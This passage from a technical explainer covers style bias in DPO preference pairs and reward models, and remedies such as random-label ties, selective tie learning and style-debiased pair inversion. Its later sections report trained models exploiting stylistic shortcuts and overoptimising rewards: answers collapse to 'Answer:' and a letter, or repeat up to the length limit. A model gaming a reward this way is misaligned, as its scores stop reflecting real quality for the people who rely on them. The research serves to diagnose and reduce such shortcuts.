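where the two p's are the rates at which the sources use the feature. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more answers from the same two models won't help. An overall gap of zero can also be misleading. If the larger model uses bullet points 40 points more often in mathematics and 40 points less often in history, the two gaps may cancel on average, but a model that recognises the subject can still pick the chosen answer 70% of the time.

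Real pairs can be very easy to separate by formatting alone. For answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Curci and colleagues recorded eleven formatting features, such as bold text and boxed results, but not length. A logistic regression on these features distinguished the larger model's answers from the smaller model's with an AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another, which they had picked as an extreme case. Some features may reflect quality as well as style. For example, a larger model may add the marker that GSM8K places before the final answer more reliably because it follows the expected format better. Curci and colleagues reply that a marker the task required would appear in both answers, but this assumes that the smaller model also follows the format.

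### Why more data does not help

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) explain why DPO learns style even from unlimited data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's content and style features. With one feature of each kind, the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers is m = θ_c c + θ_s s, where c and s are the differences in content and style, and θ_c and θ_s are their weights.

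Early in training, m is small and the loss is close to log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. Minimising the average loss over all possible pairs gives two equations, in which E stands for that average:

E[c²] θ_c + E[cs] θ_s = 2 E[c]

E[cs] θ_c + E[s²] θ_s = 2 E[s]

The style weight θ_s can differ from zero because chosen and rejected answers differ in style on average (E[s]) or because differences in style go along with differences in content (E[cs]). As a made-up example, suppose E[c²] = E[s²] = 1, E[cs] = 0.5 and E[c] = 0.2.

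| Average style difference, E[s] | Content weight | Style weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In the top row, the sources don't differ in style on average, but the correlation alone gives style a negative weight. In the bottom row, style counts as much as content.

Moya and colleagues prove that style gets some weight in all but exceptional cases. The middle row is one of the exceptions, because its pairs have exactly the average style difference we would expect from the correlation with content, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This would happen if a grader had chosen between the answers by content alone. Source labels rarely produce such a match, because two sources word even the same claims differently, which adds to the style difference.

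Collecting more pairs reduces the random error in the weights but doesn't change the averages in the equations. The style weight does no harm while style and quality remain linked as they were in training, but it lowers accuracy when the link weakens or reverses.

### Ties with random labels

The same paper's remedy is to add ties to the training set. A tie is a pair of answers with the same content but different styles, such as a text and its style-swapped copy. For each tie, a coin toss decides which answer to mark as chosen, and DPO treats the tie like any other pair.

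If the two answers in a tie differ in reward by m, the average loss over the coin toss is

½ [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)] ≈ log 2 + m²/8

for small m. The loss is lowest when the rewards are equal. For small differences, tie training therefore amounts to the squared penalty on score differences from the previous section, with λ equal to 1/8. For large differences the tie loss grows more slowly than the square, so a few extreme texts have less influence.

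In the two equations, ties add only to E[s²], because they have no content difference and their random labels make the average style difference zero. If half of the training pairs are ties, with style differences as large as those in the ordinary pairs, the style weight in the bottom row of the table falls from 0.27 to 0.11 and the content weight rises from 0.27 to 0.34. More ties would shrink the style weight further, but never to zero. The labels have to be random because always marking the casual version as chosen would teach the model to prefer casual prose.

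Moya and colleagues tested ties on a task in which a language model chooses between two hotels. Which hotel was better depended on price, distance and rating, but irrelevant attributes, such as lobby size and building age, correlated with quality in the training data. The labels recorded which hotel was better, so they were not source labels, and the test did not involve prose style.

| Link between irrelevant attributes and quality | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
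|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Removed | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Ties helped a lot without hurting performance on the original data. Oddly, the model did better with the link reversed than with it removed, though any remaining reliance on the irrelevant attributes should make the reversed test harder. Ties made up 70% of the mixture by the paper's definition. In a separate experiment with small neural networks, ties made little difference when training data was scarce, because random error then mattered more than the learned shortcut.

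#### What counts as a tie

Tie training still requires someone to decide that two answers are equally good. In a comment exchange under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the method, one participant imagines a developer who can't observe quality directly and has only a careful judgement whose correlation with quality is 0.95. The person replying agrees that ties can't take a model beyond that judgement and can only reduce its reliance on cruder cues.

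Style-swapped copies can differ in content as well as style. If the expert copies regularly gain a definition, labeling the pairs by coin toss trains the model to give definitions no credit. Moya and colleagues find that approximate ties still work when the style difference is much larger than the content difference, so checking the rewrites is as important here as it is for measurement.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give another reason for caution. In machine translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs harmed performance unless they used versions of DPO that treat a tie as a possible outcome. However, a tie in such data only means that neither output is clearly better. The outputs may still differ in content, so style-swapped copies may not cause the same harm.

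### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie adds no training signal if the model already gives both answers the same reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Selective Tie Learning* to choose a small set of ties from a larger pool. They train a model on the ordinary pairs alone, score the ties with it, and then train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

Their more exact rule ranks ties by influence, an estimate of how much adding one tie would reduce the reliance on irrelevant features. A tie pushes the style weights in proportion to tanh(m/2), which grows with the reward difference m and then levels off. But the content weights readjust in response, and some ties increase the reliance on style. Influence accounts for this readjustment, so computing it requires gradients and an estimate of the loss function's curvature.

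The rule that needs only the rewards picks the ties with the largest reward differences, whichever answer has the higher reward. Moya and colleagues prove that no other rule based on these differences does better on average, provided that the added ties have little total weight and their style differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs.

They tested both rules on the hotel task and on a task with emojis, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. In the emoji task, the safer of two answers to a prompt was always the chosen one, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. To make a tie, they removed the emojis from a copy of the safe answer. The table shows accuracy with the link reversed:

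| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest reward differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, as did 500 selected ties on emojis. On hotels, the lower-compute rule performed about as well as selecting by influence, and on emojis it performed better. The advantage over random selection shrank as the selected set approached the whole pool.

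A developer who has already run the style-swap test on a reward can apply this selection rule with almost no extra work, because each reward difference is the style effect for one text. But a large difference can also mean that the rewrite changed the content. If a copy leaves out the original's evidence, its reward may rightly drop sharply, and the rule would then select the pair as one of the most useful ties. This problem couldn't arise in the two experiments, where the ties came from removing emojis or replacing irrelevant fields. When ties come from rewritten prose, the selected ones need the closest checking.

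### Inverting pairs that differ only in style

Source-based pairs may already contain many ties. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tried to help a language model recall facts it had just learned from synthetic text, using gold answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually right on QuALITY, a set of questions about long articles and stories, as were 85% on AToKE, a set of facts that change over time, such as a footballer's club.

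In one pair, the question is how a character reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The gold answer has 76 words and the model's has 116, but both pick the same correct option for similar reasons. Standard DPO would make the model's correct answer less probable because of its style.

Yamamoto and Kawahara had another language model judge whether each rejected answer was right. They trained on the pair as usual if the rejected answer was wrong, and inverted the pair if it was right, so that the model's own answer became the chosen one. They weighted each inverted pair by p / (1 − p), where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer was wrong.

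The illustration has five pairs. Two differ in both facts and style, and three differ only in style. Every pair pushes the model one unit toward the style of the gold answers, and the two factual pairs also push it one unit toward the facts. Here p is 2/5, so the weight is 2/3.

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total push toward facts | Total push toward gold style |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them, as in standard DPO | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
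| Drop them | 2 | 2 |
| Invert them with weight 2/3 | 2 | 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0 |

Dropping the style-only pairs isn't enough, because the factual pairs differ in style too.

#### Results against standard DPO

| Training after the synthetic text | QuALITY accuracy | AToKE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Standard DPO, usual settings | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| DPO corrected for length only | 57.3% | not tested |
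| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 98.2% |

On QuALITY, the improvement is modest. Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. After tuning, standard DPO scored about the same as the model without further training. The DPO figures come from the best point in each training run.

The evidence that inversion caused the gain on QuALITY is also weaker than it looks. Yamamoto and Kawahara report that accuracy fell from 59.2% to 55.8% when they removed the style-only pairs instead of inverting them, but the run without inversion used twice the learning rate. At that higher rate, the full method reached 56.6%, only 0.8 points above the run without inversion. They argue that a higher learning rate on fewer pairs is roughly equivalent to a lower one on more pairs, which would make the 3.4-point difference the fairer comparison.

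The AToKE results are more convincing, although they come from single runs. Standard DPO did worse than no further training on three models, and style-debiased DPO did better on all three. Standard DPO lowered the score by 1.1 points for the model whose rejected answers were mostly wrong, and by 14.7 and 35.9 points for the two models whose rejected answers were about 85% right.

#### One shared style difference

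The cancellation assumes that every pair has the same difference in style. This is plausible when all gold answers follow one template and a single model writes all the rejected ones. Yamamoto and Kawahara used two formats, multiple choice and free text, but the share of wrong answers was almost the same in both (33.4% and 33.6%), so little of the style difference remained after the cancellation.

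A journal and a forum would probably break the assumption. Suppose the rejected forum answer is wrong in 60% of medical pairs and 20% of computing pairs, with equal numbers of each. Overall p is 0.4 and the weight is 2/3. The remaining push toward the journal's style is then 0.6 − 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.33 per pair, in medicine and 0.2 − 0.8 × 2/3, or −0.33, in computing. These cancel overall, but the model could still learn to score the journal's style higher in medicine and the forum's higher in computing. Calculating a separate weight for each subject (1.5 for medicine and 0.25 for computing) would fix this example, as long as style differences are similar within each subject.

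The method also depends heavily on the judge. The judge found about 11% of the rejected QuALITY answers wrong when it saw only the two answers. The figure rose to about 33% when the judge also saw the source article and the score depended partly on wording shared with the article. Part of the rise came from errors the judge had missed, but an answer could also lose points for wording that differed from the article's, which would let style affect the label again. If a gold answer is slightly more complete than a rejected answer that counts as right, inverting the pair teaches the model to prefer the less complete one.

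Random labels don't require assuming a shared style difference, because they don't use one bias to cancel another, but they leave part of the original bias in place. Inversion completely removes the average bias at the start of training, but not the effect of a correlation between style and content. Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest comparing the two treatments on the same pairs, which they have not yet done.

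### When a model trains against the reward

A small style effect does more harm in a reward than in a filter. If a filter gives expert style an extra 0.5, the decision changes only for documents near the threshold. Training against a reward can change every answer. With a fixed reward r, the ideal result of training is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(y) / β)

With β at 0.1, the value Yamamoto and Kawahara used for DPO, raising an answer's reward by 0.5 multiplies its probability relative to the alternative by e⁵, or about 148. A model that used to write casually 99% of the time would then write in expert style about 60% of the time, even if the content were no better.

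Style is also easier for a model to change than knowledge, and it can go well beyond anything in the training pairs, as the bold headings did in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. So a reward that depends mostly on content can still change style a lot if the model can't improve the content further.

Curci and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect for source labels. They trained the same models on two kinds of pairs. In the original dataset, many models had written the answers and a language model had judged them. In the new datasets, two models from one family wrote the answers, and the larger model's answer was always the chosen one. They also mixed the models from several families, and in a final version used nine models ranked by benchmark results. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

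| Model in training | Many sources with a judge | One pair of sources (average of five pairs) | Mixed sources, no new models | Nine ranked sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

During training on one pair of sources, the chosen answer had the higher reward about 27% more often than with the original data. The models thus became much better at telling the sources apart, but they gained little on the benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the models exploiting stylistic shortcuts.

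They acknowledge that their test of the cause is indirect, because they didn't change the style of any answers. A judge's labels may also be harder to predict than source labels for reasons unrelated to style. If one pair of sources creates a shortcut, mixing sources should weaken it, and the results partly support this. But the larger gains came with the nine ranked sources, whose answers also differed in quality. The ranking used three of the seven benchmarks, and the most consistent gains were on one of those three, a test of following instructions. Mixing sources without adding new models had a much smaller effect.

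The results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs matched data graded by GPT-4o. The reason is hard to identify because the two experiments used different sources and benchmarks. Curci and colleagues report that the developers of Olmo 3 found size-based pairs and judged pairs to provide complementary information, which would be a reason to combine them.

Correcting the style bias at the start of training doesn't stop a model from getting worse during long training. At the higher learning rate, both standard and style-debiased DPO finished about 6 points below their best QuALITY accuracy, which Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute to overoptimising the reward. Halving the rate reduced the drop to between 1 and 1.5 points. At the lower rate, style-debiased DPO still repeated itself up to the length limit in 14% of answers by the end of training, compared with 2.8% at its best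 point. Correcting for one feature can also leave the model free to exploit others. When only length was corrected for, the model's answers shrank to "Answer:" and a letter, the ending of every multiple-choice gold answer.

None of these experiments ran a style-swap test on a reward and then trained a model against it. A developer could measure this directly by training the same model against several rewards with different style effects but similar content effects, then having graders judge the content of its answers from plain lists of claims. A separate measure of register would show how far the style had moved. If the answers kept becoming more formal while their content grades stayed flat, the developer would also know when to stop training.
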